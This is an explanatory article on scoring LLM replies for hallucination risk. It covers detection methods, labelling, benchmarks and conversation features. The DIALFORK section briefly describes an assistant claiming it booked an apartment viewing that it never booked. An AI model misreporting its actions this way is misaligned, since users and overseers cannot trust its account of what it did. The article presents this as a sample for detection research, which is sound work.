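# Detecting hallucinations in model responses with risk scores built from conversation features

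## What a hallucination risk score is

A hallucination risk score is a number that a program assigns to a reply from a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A higher score means the program estimates that the reply is more likely to contain a hallucination, which is content that conflicts with the facts, with what the user supplied, or with earlier parts of the conversation. Language models write by predicting one word or word fragment after another, and their false sentences can be as fluent as their true ones. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, found hallucinations in about three of every ten replies they examined from real 2023 chats. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that many deployed systems produce far too much text for people to check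 every reply by hand. Reviewers can use risk scores to decide which replies to check first.

### Three kinds of conflict

The three kinds come from *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) that gives an example of each. A fact-conflicting hallucination contradicts established knowledge. For example, a model is asked who Afonso II of Portugal's mother was and answers Urraca of Castile, when the correct answer is Dulce Berenguer of Barcelona. An input-conflicting hallucination departs from the user's material or request, as when a model summarises a passage about a friend called Hill and calls him Lucas. A context-conflicting hallucination contradicts the model's own earlier text, as when a reply introduces Adam Silver as commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, and a few sentences later calls the commissioner Stern.

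*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) instead divides hallucinations into two types. Factuality hallucinations conflict with facts about the world, while faithfulness hallucinations conflict with the user's instructions, the supplied context or other parts of the reply. Faithfulness hallucinations include both input and context conflicts, so results reported under one scheme are usually easy to translate into the other.

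Some cases are harder to classify. Statements such as a proposed idea for a research paper contradict nothing because nobody can check them. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as fact-conflicting to keep the rule clear, and acknowledge that many researchers disagree. Anyone building a detector has to decide early how to treat such content, since the same reply would be a hallucination under one convention and sound under the other. The input-conflicting category is also broad. Ren and colleagues include in it a reply that described the effects of amphetamine when the user had asked how to make the drug, although the conflict there is that the reply didn't answer the question.

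A poor reply is not necessarily a hallucination. If a user asks for the capital of France and the model answers "the capital of a European country", the reply is useless but true. A guide to changing a tyre that stops after two of its four steps is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues distinguish such failures from hallucination. This distinction matters for any detector that treats a user's annoyance as a sign of hallucination, because these other failures can annoy users too.

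### From a reply to a flag

This invented example illustrates how the parts of a detector work. A user who has already asked a chatbot two questions about a town asks when the library on Harrow Street opened and who designed it. The chatbot answers, "The library opened in 1911. Edward Hale designed it."

The detector first computes conversation features, which are quantities that a program can calculate from the visible conversation. Here the turn number is three. The reply is nine words long and has no hedging words such as "probably". It contains two specifics, a date and a name, that do not appear earlier in the chat.

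The classifier is the rule that converts features into a risk score. In this example it is a plain sum that starts at 0.20, adds 0.05 for each turn after the first and 0.15 for each new name or date, and subtracts 0.10 for each hedging word. Length does not affect the score. The library reply scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30, or 0.60. The operator has set a threshold of 0.50, and the detector flags any reply that scores above it, including this one. The operator can then hold the reply back, show a warning beside it or pass it to a reviewer.

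The amounts in the sum are called weights, and in a real detector they come from data. Someone gathers past replies and labels each one as hallucinated or sound. In the library example, a person might check the town archive, find that the building opened in 1924, and label the reply "hallucinated". A fitting procedure then searches for weights that give hallucinated replies higher scores than sound ones. People also use labels to test the finished detector. A new reply in live use has no label, which is why a score is needed.

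Some published scores rise with the risk of hallucination and others fall, and a reader who confuses the two will mistake a good detector for a bad one. Bouchard and Chauhan define a confidence score *c* between 0 and 1, where a higher value means a hallucination is less likely, and they predict a hallucination when *c* is below a threshold *t*. Defining the risk as 1 − *c* gives the same detector, which flags a reply when the risk is above 1 − *t*.

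ROC-AUC is the usual measure of how well a score separates hallucinated replies from sound ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated reply scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half.

### Other ways to detect a hallucination

Conversation features compete with five other kinds of evidence, and the choice among them often depends on what the operator can get at.

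| Method | Access it needs | Cost for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against sources | The reply, and a database, document collection or web search that covers the subject | A search and a comparison for each claim; slow |
| Sampling several answers | The question, and the ability to run the model on it again | Several extra answers, then a comparison of their meanings |
| Reading token probabilities | The probability the model gave to each word fragment it wrote | Next to nothing beyond the original reply |
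| Reading internal states | The numbers inside the model as it runs | A small calculation, once someone has trained the detector |
| Asking a judge model | The question and reply, and a model to assess them | At least one more model call |
| Conversation features | The visible conversation | Next to nothing for simple counts; a model call for features that need interpretation |

Checking a reply against sources is the most direct method. A program splits the reply into separate claims, retrieves evidence for each and compares the two. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the retrieved figure is 5.00%. The program flags the mismatch, and the reviewer can see from the retrieved figure what is wrong. However, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*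 (2025) judges the claim-checking pipelines SAFE and FActScore too slow and costly to run while a model is still writing. The sources may also lack facts that are obscure, very recent or copyright-restricted.

Sampling needs no source, because the program puts the same question to the model several times and measures how far the answers agree, on the theory that a model that is guessing will give different answers. Bouchard and Chauhan took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and generated fifteen extra answers to each question. For some of their scores, they used a separate language-inference model to estimate whether pairs of answers contradicted each other. On a benchmark of arithmetic word problems, with answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the best sampling score reached a ROC-AUC of 0.88. But a consistency check misses the "stubborn" hallucinations that *From Flat Facts to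 Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes, in which the model gives the same false answer in sample after sample.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and computes a probability for each token before choosing it. *HALT* (2026) detects hallucinations by treating these probabilities as a sequence over time. It reuses the probabilities computed while the model wrote the reply, so obtaining them takes no extra computation. Simpler scores take the geometric mean of the probabilities or the lowest one. In Bouchard and Chauhan's tests, the lowest-probability score did very well on one set of open factual questions but ranked near the bottom on school mathematics, which suggests that a ranking from a single benchmark may not hold on others. They could not compute this score for GPT-3.5, one of their two models, because their access did not include the probabilities.

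Some detectors use the model's internal states. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier, or probe, can learn which patterns in them tend to accompany hallucinations. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) uses outside evidence only to train such a probe, which then needs just the activations. A probe can run while the model is still writing its reply. But a company using a model through a commercial API normally can't access its activations. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026) reviewed 50 studies and counted 34 methods that work without internal states or token probabilities and 16 that need them. They attribute the difference to the dominance of closed models in the market.

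The same review found a judge model in seventeen of the studies, more than any other technique. The program shows a language model the question and the reply and asks whether the reply is correct. This is simple to set up, but the judge can hallucinate too, and even a better judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging. On the arithmetic problems where sampling reached 0.88, the better of Bouchard and Chauhan's two judges scored 0.51, hardly better than chance. Ren and colleagues tried six open-weight models as judges of real conversations, and the best had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 63.9%. Majority votes among several models did no better than the best single model. None of these judges is a leading model of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current systems would do.

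### Why use conversation features, and what they cannot show

Conversation features have practical advantages over these other methods. They need no reference text or second answer from the model, and they work on closed models as well as open ones because they use only the conversation. A program can count words, turns and hedges in every reply that a busy service produces, but more ambitious features take more computation. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied seventeen properties of questions, such as whether a question is specific enough to answer, and used a language model to classify the questions.

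They had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer up to six paraphrases of each of 369,837 questions, then sorted the questions into safe, borderline and risky by the number of wrong answers. A question that lacked specificity had about 2.4 times the odds of falling into a riskier category, with the other measured features held equal. Without adjusting for those features, the rank correlation between lack of specificity and risk was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. The feature is therefore useful for predicting risk across many questions but is weak evidence about any one of them.

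A true reply and a false one get the same score if their features match. Suppose the chatbot had written, "The library opened in 1924. Ruth Calder designed it", and this were true. The turn number, the word count, the absence of hedges and the two new specifics would be the same, so the classifier would return 0.60 again and the detector would flag a correct reply. No choice of weights would change this, because the features are identical whether the reply gives 1911 or 1924. The score shows only that replies of this sort are often wrong. Establishing that a particular claim is false requires checking the facts, so a score that is quick to compute makes most sense as a first filter before a slower check.

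### Before, during and after the reply

The same method can run at three points in a conversation, with more to go on at each.

Before the model has written anything, the detector has only the question and the earlier turns. In the library example, it can use only the starting value and the turn number, which give a forecast of 0.30. In *Is There No Such Thing As A Bad Question?*, Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2024) built a similar forecaster, HalluciBot, which learns directly from the text of the question instead of a hand-made list of features. HalluciBot makes no call to a large language model when in use, but creating its labels took some 2.2 million answers from GPT-3.5. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of 369,837 questions in six wordings, and they marked a question as risky if any of the six answers was wrong. HalluciBot then classified 69.5% of test questions correctly, a modest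 gain over always answering "risky", which would have been correct for about 59% of them. Still, a forecast at this stage allows the question to be reworded, or sent to a system that looks things up, before the model writes a false reply.

Once the model has written its reply, the detector can use the reply's length, wording and new specifics, and the library score rises to 0.60. This is the last chance to block the reply before the user reads it. Bouchard and Chauhan illustrate what blocking can achieve, though they use a sampling score instead of conversation features. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 28% of one set of open questions correctly, but among answers with a confidence above 0.6, 63% were correct. If the other answers are blocked, the user gets no answer to those questions.

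The user's next message can change the score again. If the user writes back that the plaque by the door gives 1924, a classifier that adds 0.25 for a correction raises the library reply's score to 0.85. Designers of voice assistants used such signals before chatbots became common. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists rephrased requests, interruptions, abandoned conversations and follow-ups that begin with "no" as signs of dissatisfaction. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that, in chatbot logs, more than half of users' messages in later turns contained feedback on the previous reply, most of it negative.

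User feedback is plentiful, but it is hard to detect and interpret. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, search whole conversations for feedback, it found 36% of the messages that contained any. Much of what users object to is also unrelated to whether the reply is true. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a label on the *y*-axis of a plot, which shows that the reply left something out but gives no reason to think the rest of it is false.

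## Labelling replies as hallucinated or sound

Users complain about many things besides false statements, so a complaint can't serve as the label, and someone has to check the replies. Before the checking starts, the builder has to decide whether each label covers one claim, one reply or a whole conversation.

### Claim, reply or conversation

The hallucination rate depends on whether replies or conversations are counted. In AuthenHallu, a collection of real conversations with two replies each, Ren and colleagues found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%) but in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%), because a conversation counts if either reply is hallucinated. If the hallucinated replies had been spread at random, about 53% of conversations would have had at least one. The actual figure is lower because hallucinations cluster. The counts imply that both replies were hallucinated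 in 88 of the 163 conversations. Two replies from one conversation are therefore not independent, and a test on these 800 replies provides somewhat less evidence than a test on 800 independent ones.

Counting errors per claim gives a third rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts typical of ChatGPT traffic, in which a language model with web access graded the factual claims in each reply. According to the results chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, the older model o3 made errors in 12.7% of its claims, while 22.0% of its replies contained at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim rate includes minor errors and the reply rate doesn't, so the gap between them understates the effect of the unit counted. The size of an improvement also depends on the unit. Between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main,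 the claim rate fell by 26% and the reply rate by 44%.

If a reply is labelled hallucinated whenever it contains a false claim, long replies will get that label more often than short ones, even when their individual sentences are just as reliable. For example, if every claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, a reply with two claims has about a 10% chance of containing a false one, and a reply with twenty has a 64% chance.

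A detector that scores replies needs labels for replies. Labelling each claim in a reply takes longer, but the reply label can be worked out from the claim labels, and not the other way round. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the HaluEval 2.0 benchmark, which measures hallucination at both levels. Its "micro" rate is the share of false statements in each reply, and its "macro" rate is the share of replies with at least one false statement.

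### The turn where a conversation goes wrong

In a long conversation, the operator may want to know when the assistant first went wrong. *DIALFORK* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this task. It covers procedural hallucination, in which the assistant departs from the steps it should follow. This differs from hallucination in the sense used so far, because every sentence the assistant writes may be true. In one example, a user wants to book an apartment viewing, and the assistant says it has booked one, although it hasn't asked which apartment the user wants to see.

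The labels come from the way the researchers made the conversations. Two copies of Gemma4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, played a customer and an assistant in 2,134 service conversations. The researchers then replayed each conversation from the same random seed and inserted an instruction for the assistant to deviate at one of four points. They labelled that turn as the start of the deviation. With four kinds of deviation at four points, the collection grew to 36,278 conversations. Human annotators placed the start at exactly the labelled turn in 67% of cases and within one assistant turn of it in 77%, so even people find it hard to locate.

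Burdisso and colleagues tested detectors with and without sight of later turns.

| Detector and what it could see | Average error, in turns | Altered conversations flagged | Normal conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detectors, only the turns so far | 1.9–2.2 | 93–95% | 12–16% |
| Five language models, the whole conversation | 4.5–6.5 | 72–83% | 10–30% |
| The same five, with the prescribed steps as well | 1.8–2.6 | 93–97% | 17–82% |

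The statistical detectors group turns by meaning, learn from normal conversations on the same tasks which kind of turn usually follows which, and flag the first unlikely step. The language models were given no examples, and that difference could easily account for the result, so the result does not show that seeing the later turns does harm. The conversations are also simulated.

Annotators may read the whole conversation before labelling a reply, since a later turn can expose an earlier mistake. But the features for a detector that will run live can use only the turns available when it scores the reply.

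### Hallucinations written to order

The easiest way to obtain hallucinated replies is to prompt a model to write them. In *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a supporting passage, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". Their prompt described four kinds of error: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, answering at the wrong level of detail, and drawing a conclusion the passage doesn't support. It also limited the false answer to about five words more than the true one. In the prompt's example, the question is which US highway gives access to Zilpo Road, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S. Highway 70.

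Li and colleagues used ChatGPT to produce 10,000 hallucinated examples for each of three tasks: answering questions, holding a conversation based on supplied facts, and summarising news. For each example, ChatGPT wrote two false responses, one from the complete prompt and one after receiving the instructions bit by bit in a conversation. In a separate step, it picked the more plausible one.

Nobody had to check these 30,000 labels, but they are poorly suited to a risk score. The sound answers come from existing datasets and ChatGPT wrote all the hallucinated ones, so a classifier may do well just by recognising ChatGPT's style. When Li and colleagues tested models on the examples, they picked the true or the false version at random, so about half the answers were hallucinated, regardless of how often hallucinations occur in real use. The labels also count answers that are merely too general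 as hallucinated, whereas Zhang and colleagues put true but useless replies in a separate category.

A second approach is to collect questions and let a model answer them normally. Ren and colleagues give two examples, PHD and FELM. PHD's makers took names from Wikipedia and had models write an entry for each, while FELM draws on Quora and older benchmarks. The errors in this approach are the model's own, but someone has to find them. Ren and colleagues object that collected questions are simpler and more alike than the ones users write.

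HaluEval also contains a set of this sort. Li and colleagues took 52,000 instructions from a public training set, had ChatGPT answer each three times, and kept the 5,000 whose answers differed most. Human labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the replies, or 19.5%. The selection favoured questions on which ChatGPT's answers were unstable, so this figure doesn't estimate its overall hallucination rate; *HalluLens* raises the same concern about HaluEval 2.0. The selection also tends to drop questions to which ChatGPT gave the same false answer three times, so such errors are probably scarce in the set.

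### AuthenHallu and real conversations

Real chats avoid both problems, but labelling each reply takes much more work. Ren and colleagues started from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and 25 different models. They kept conversations in English with exactly two questions and two replies, and dropped any with redacted names, unsafe content, missing or duplicate text, or questions shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. About 48,000 conversations remained.

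A clustering program then grouped these conversations by the wording of the first question. Ren and colleagues discarded groups made up mainly of requests for stories or code, which they considered too hard to judge objectively. This left about 25,600 conversations in 24 groups. They selected 400 by taking the conversations nearest each group's centre, in numbers proportional to the group's size. Choosing from the centre favours typical questions, so unusual requests are probably rarer in AuthenHallu than in the original logs.

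Three annotators with computer science degrees independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. One of the three then labelled the other 200 alone. On the shared half, Fleiss's kappa was 0.591. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If annotators call 31% of replies hallucinated, two of them will agree about 57% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.591 corresponds to agreement on roughly 82% of replies. Li and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.811 for their 5,000 ChatGPT replies, or about 94% agreement by the same calculation. Some of that difference may come from recruitment, since they hired the thirty candidates whose trial labels best matched the researchers' own. Annotators can also agree on a wrong label if they rely on the same mistaken web page.

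Of the 251 hallucinated replies, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's input and only 9 with the conversation itself. The rate varied enormously by topic:

| Topic of the first question | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Maths and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendars | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
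| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
| Casual conversation | 14% |
| Jokes | 0% |

The 800 replies cover 24 topics, an average of only 33 each, so small differences between rows mean little. But the difference between arithmetic and small talk is too large to dismiss, so a feature that only detects maths questions will predict hallucination in this collection.

AuthenHallu's overall rate of about three hallucinated replies in ten comes mostly from small models that are now more than three years old, so it is not a reliable estimate for current models. The chats took place between April and August 2023. Nearly half (45.75%) were with Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model, and only five (1.25%) were with GPT-4. OpenAI measured a rate of 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking in 2025, but that figure isn't directly comparable because it counts only major factual errors by a model that could browse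 the web.

Of the six language models that Ren and colleagues tested as judges, Qwen-3-32B did best on single exchanges, with an F1 of 63.9%. It flagged 256 replies, 162 of them correctly, and missed 89 hallucinations. Flagging every reply would have given an F1 of about 48%, and Mistral-7B, which caught only 28% of the hallucinations, scored lower than that. Gemma-3-27B caught the most, 72%, but nearly half of its flags were false alarms. Showing the models the first exchange while they judged the second raised Qwen's F1 slightly, to 64.3%, and lowered the other models' scores.

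These scores fall short of 100% partly because people also disagree about some of the replies. When Ren and colleagues compared their annotators with one another on the same measure, the average was only 73.8%.

### Refusals, opinions and creative writing

Some replies fit neither label. For questions with one right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* separates accurate responses, errors and abstentions, where the model doesn't offer an answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The figures for o4-mini were 24%, 75% and 1%. A labeller who counted abstentions as hallucinations would rate the two models about equally, at 78% and 76%.

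Refusals are best given their own label and left out of the main comparison. They contain stock phrases that any classifier can learn, so counting them as sound inflates the result. Suppose a detector has a ROC-AUC of 0.70 on ordinary replies. If refusals make up a fifth of the sound replies and always get the lowest risk scores, the ROC-AUC rises to 0.76 (0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1), although the detector is no better at finding false statements. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removed conversations that ended in an immediate refusal before sampling 100,000 real chats for annotation. The exception is a refusal that gives a false reason, such as claiming that the user attached no file when the user did. It contains a hallucination and should be labelled as one.

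Annotators should separate opinions from factual claims and label a reply by the claims. If a reply contains both "Hale was the finest architect of his day" and "Hale designed twelve libraries", its label should come from the second sentence, because an annotator can't settle whether the first is true. A reply that contains only opinion goes into a separate category, like a refusal.

Users who ask for fiction want invented people and events, so conflict with the facts is the wrong test. Annotators can still mark conflicts with the request or with earlier text, such as when the user wants a story about a girl called Ana and the heroine becomes Maria halfway through. Leaving out creative writing altogether, as Ren and colleagues did, is simpler, but their cut of story and code groups removed nearly half of the conversations that had passed the earlier filters. A detector trained on the rest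 will still score a poem, so whoever runs it needs a way to recognise requests for creative writing and withhold the score.

### How wrong labels lower ROC-AUC

However careful the rules, some labels will be wrong. Let *a* be the share of replies labelled hallucinated that are really sound, and *b* the share labelled sound that are really hallucinated. If the mistakes are unrelated to the risk score among replies of the same true kind, then

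measured ROC-AUC = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true ROC-AUC − 0.5)

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) proved this in a slightly different form in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached the same relation in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* by sorting pairs of examples, an argument that is easy to follow with a numerical example.

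If a detector has a true ROC-AUC of 0.80 and 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, its expected measured ROC-AUC is 0.74. This is the chance that a random reply labelled hallucinated scores higher than a random reply labelled sound. Both labels are right in 81% of such pairs, and the reply labelled hallucinated scores higher in 80% of those. Both labels are wrong in 1% of pairs, which reverses the expected order and lowers the chance to 20%. In the remaining 18%, the two replies are really of the same kind, so the chance is 50%. The total is 0.648 + 0.002 + 0.090, or 0.74.

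Such errors shrink the gap between two detectors' scores but, on average, don't change which one scores higher. True values of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.74 and 0.70, which take more data to tell apart. A perfect detector would score only 0.90. Comparing detectors across datasets is riskier, because the detector tested on cleaner labels has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

*a* and *b* are not the annotators' error rates, because they also depend on how many replies are hallucinated. Suppose an annotator misjudges 10% of hallucinated replies and 10% of sound ones. If 300 of 1,000 replies are hallucinated, the "hallucinated" pile will hold 270 real cases and 70 mistakes, so *a* is about 21%, while *b* is under 5%. The detector with a true ROC-AUC of 0.80 will then have a measured ROC-AUC of 0.72. If only 50 of the 1,000 are hallucinated, the pile will hold 45 real cases and 95 mistakes,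 and the measured ROC-AUC will fall to 0.59. Annotators accurate enough to label replies from the error-prone models of 2023 can therefore produce nearly useless labels for a model that seldom hallucinates.

The formula fails when labelling mistakes depend on the score. If tired annotators pass long, fluent replies without checking them, or an automatic labeller favours short answers, a detector that uses length can appear better or worse than it is. A builder can look for this by having a careful second person recheck a random sample of the replies under each label. The recheck gives estimates of *a* and *b*, and shows whether mislabelled replies have unusual scores compared with correctly labelled replies of the same true kind. If they do, the formula can't be used to correct the result.

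## Choosing features from the conversation

A good feature takes different values in hallucinated and accurate replies. A program can also compute it by the time the operator needs the score, which may be before the reply, just after it, or after the user reacts.

### The question

Watson and colleagues measured 21 features of each question in their study of GPT-4o. For 17 of them, GPT-4o itself read the question along with a definition and five examples, then answered yes or no. Ordinary software measured the other four: the question's length, its number of clauses, and two measures of how deeply its grammar is nested.

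The table shows twelve of the yes-or-no features. An odds ratio above 1 means that questions with the feature fell into riskier categories more often, with the other measured features held equal. The last column gives the change in the chance that GPT-4o failed on at least four of six paraphrases when the feature was present, among questions that had similar other features and came from similar datasets.

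| Feature of the question | Meaning or example | Odds ratio | Change in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of specificity | "Tell me about Tesla" (the company, the cars or the stock?) | 2.38 | +20 to +21 |
| Clause complexity | Several subordinate clauses | 1.76 | +8 to +10 |
| Negation | "Which vaccines are not mRNA-based?" | 1.36 | No estimate |
| Excessive details | Asides that don't affect the answer | 1.28 | No estimate |
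| Anaphora | "It" or "that paper", with nothing in the question to show what it refers to | 1.24 | +6 to +7 |
| Ambiguous words | "Mercury", the planet or the element | 1.10 | About +1.5 |
| Rare words | "Heteroscedasticity" | 1.10 | About +1 |
| Named entities | People, organisations, places | 1.01 | 0 |
| Specialist subject | Technical terms from one field | 1.00 | 0 to +1 |
| Superlatives | "The fastest marine mammal" | 0.90 | About −3 |
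| Clear intention | An explicit task, such as "summarize" | 0.85 | No estimate |
| Answerability | The question has a verifiable answer | 0.33 | No estimate |

A vague question forces the model to guess what the user means. If it guesses the wrong Tesla, its answer may not match the benchmark's even if every sentence is true. In a real chat, the previous turn often makes the meaning clear. For example, "How does it compare with that paper?" can't be understood on its own, but it is clear after three messages about two papers. A program that computes specificity or anaphora for a chatbot should therefore use the earlier turns as well as the question.

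Answerability has the largest effect in the table, but it is hard to interpret. GPT-4o both judged whether a question was answerable and tried to answer it, so the feature may partly measure GPT-4o's knowledge. About 93% of the questions counted as answerable, and the rest differed from them in too many other ways for a fair comparison. The paper also reports large gaps in predicted risk between questions with and without each feature, but such gaps are expected because the prediction already uses the feature.

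Two of the software measurements had the opposite relationship with risk from the one the table suggests. Questions that GPT-4o judged to have complex clauses had higher risk, but a higher clause count from the parser was associated with lower risk (an odds ratio of 0.77). Longer questions also had lower risk overall (0.81). The most likely reason is the mix of tasks. Some questions came with a passage containing the answer, and the paper describes its length feature as covering question and passage together. GPT-4o's results were risky for only 8% of these long inputs, against 23% for multiple-choice questions and 45% for questions with neither a passage nor options. Within this last group, longer questions were riskier, so a builder who fitted one weight for length to the whole collection would get the direction wrong for them.

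The simplest question feature this suggests is whether the user has supplied a text that contains the answer. The same information helped HalluciBot, the earlier forecaster from Watson and colleagues. Its classifier is built around RoBERTa, a small language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Adding the task type raised the classifier's accuracy from 64.1% to 73.0% on the validation questions and from 66.1% to 69.0% on the test questions.

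HalluciBot's final F1 on the test set was 76.0%, only slightly above the 74.4% that a program would have scored by calling every question risky. Multiple-choice questions made up 94% of the test set but only 15% of the training set, and few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions.

### The reply

Reply length is measured in words or tokens. Longer replies are riskier mainly because they usually make more factual claims. Counting those claims measures the cause more directly, since a long reply may be mostly encouragement or code. Length can also separate replies with hallucinations from those without simply because of how a benchmark was built, which needs a separate check.

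The hedging feature counts expressions such as "probably", "I think" and "as far as I know", usually per hundred words. It is uncertain whether hedges should raise or lower the risk score. A hedge may show that the model is guessing, which would raise the risk, but a hedged sentence also asserts less, so an annotator may be less likely to call it false. For the second reason, the library example subtracted 0.10 for each hedge. A word list also counts irrelevant hedges. In "I think you'll like this building, which opened in 1911", "I think" does not apply to the date.

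Models also differ greatly in how often they express doubt. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) gave three small open-weight models 999 yes-or-no questions, with "I don't know" as a permitted answer. DeepSeek-7B answered "I don't know" to 42% of the questions, was wrong on 44% and was right on 14%. Phi-4-mini answered "I don't know" to 1% and was wrong on 38%, while Qwen2.5-7B did so on 10% and was wrong on 19%. The model that expressed doubt most often was the least reliable when it did answer. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a good reason to compare a reply's hedging with the same model's usual rate.

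The third feature is the number of specific names, dates, figures and citations that the reply introduces without a source. The model has to recall each one correctly. A program can find them with a named-entity recogniser, which marks names and dates in text, and then discard any that appeared earlier in the conversation. The feature counts only specifics in the reply because names in the question made no difference in the GPT-4o study.

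A specific claim can be hallucinated even when it has a citation. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around cited claims. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A language model played the user and wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three replies. Every question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

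To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject except coding, where they used all 200. An automatic judge based on GPT-5-mini checked up to five cited claims per reply. It searched the web, opened the sources, including PDFs, and labelled a claim hallucinated if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support the claim. For coding, it looked for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist and gave the whole reply one label. On roughly 120 claims about research papers, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference was real and 88% on whether it supported the claim.

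| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
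| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8% | 74.6% | 55.7% | 88.1% | 88.6% |
| GLM-4.7 thinking | 77.1% | 59.2% | 67.7% | 90.9% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% | 95.7% | 92.9% |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 80.1% | 61.8% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The six other configurations averaged between 58.8% and 75.9%. The questions are deliberately hard, and a true claim with the wrong year in its citation counts as hallucinated, so these rates do not mean that most of what the models wrote was false. All the models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the newest systems.

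Sources that did not support the claim were more common than invented sources. On the research questions, GPT-5.2-thinking without web search got the reference wrong for 28% of claims, and the cited source did not support the claim in 74% of cases. With web search, the figures fell to 6% and 52%. A feature that treated every cited claim as safe would miss most of these errors. Evidence that the model searched, such as a search result visible in the conversation, is more reassuring than a citation, though about half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond their sources when it used web search.

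Models are more likely to hallucinate specific details about obscure subjects. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but little known and others invented. The models were more likely to guess about the real works and to decline questions about the invented ones. The coding results fit this pattern, with GPT-5 hallucinating in 29% of its replies about Python and 62% of those about Elixir, a less popular language. A program could estimate obscurity by checking whether a named person or work has an encyclopedia page.

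The same benchmark gives a reason for caution about using reply length as a feature. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 made 1,267 checkable claims with reasoning off and 1,477 at the highest reasoning setting, but its hallucination rate fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. This contrasts with Fan and colleagues' suggestion that more detailed replies create more opportunities for hallucination. The extra reasoning probably accounts for the improvement, but a detector given only the text would have to learn that the more detailed replies were safer.

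### The earlier conversation

Turn number is the easiest history feature to compute. In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose over the three turns for legal, research and medical questions and fell for coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. For research questions, they counted the wrong references from the first turn that came back later:

| Model | Wrong references in the first turn | Number that reappeared | Share |
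|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Most wrong references never reappeared, and the count doesn't show how much of the rise is due to those that did. The questions also changed from turn to turn. In legal conversations, the simulated user was told to ask a follow-up question that was "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles", which may have been harder to answer than the opening question. In coding, Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the change in questions, because conversations began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function.

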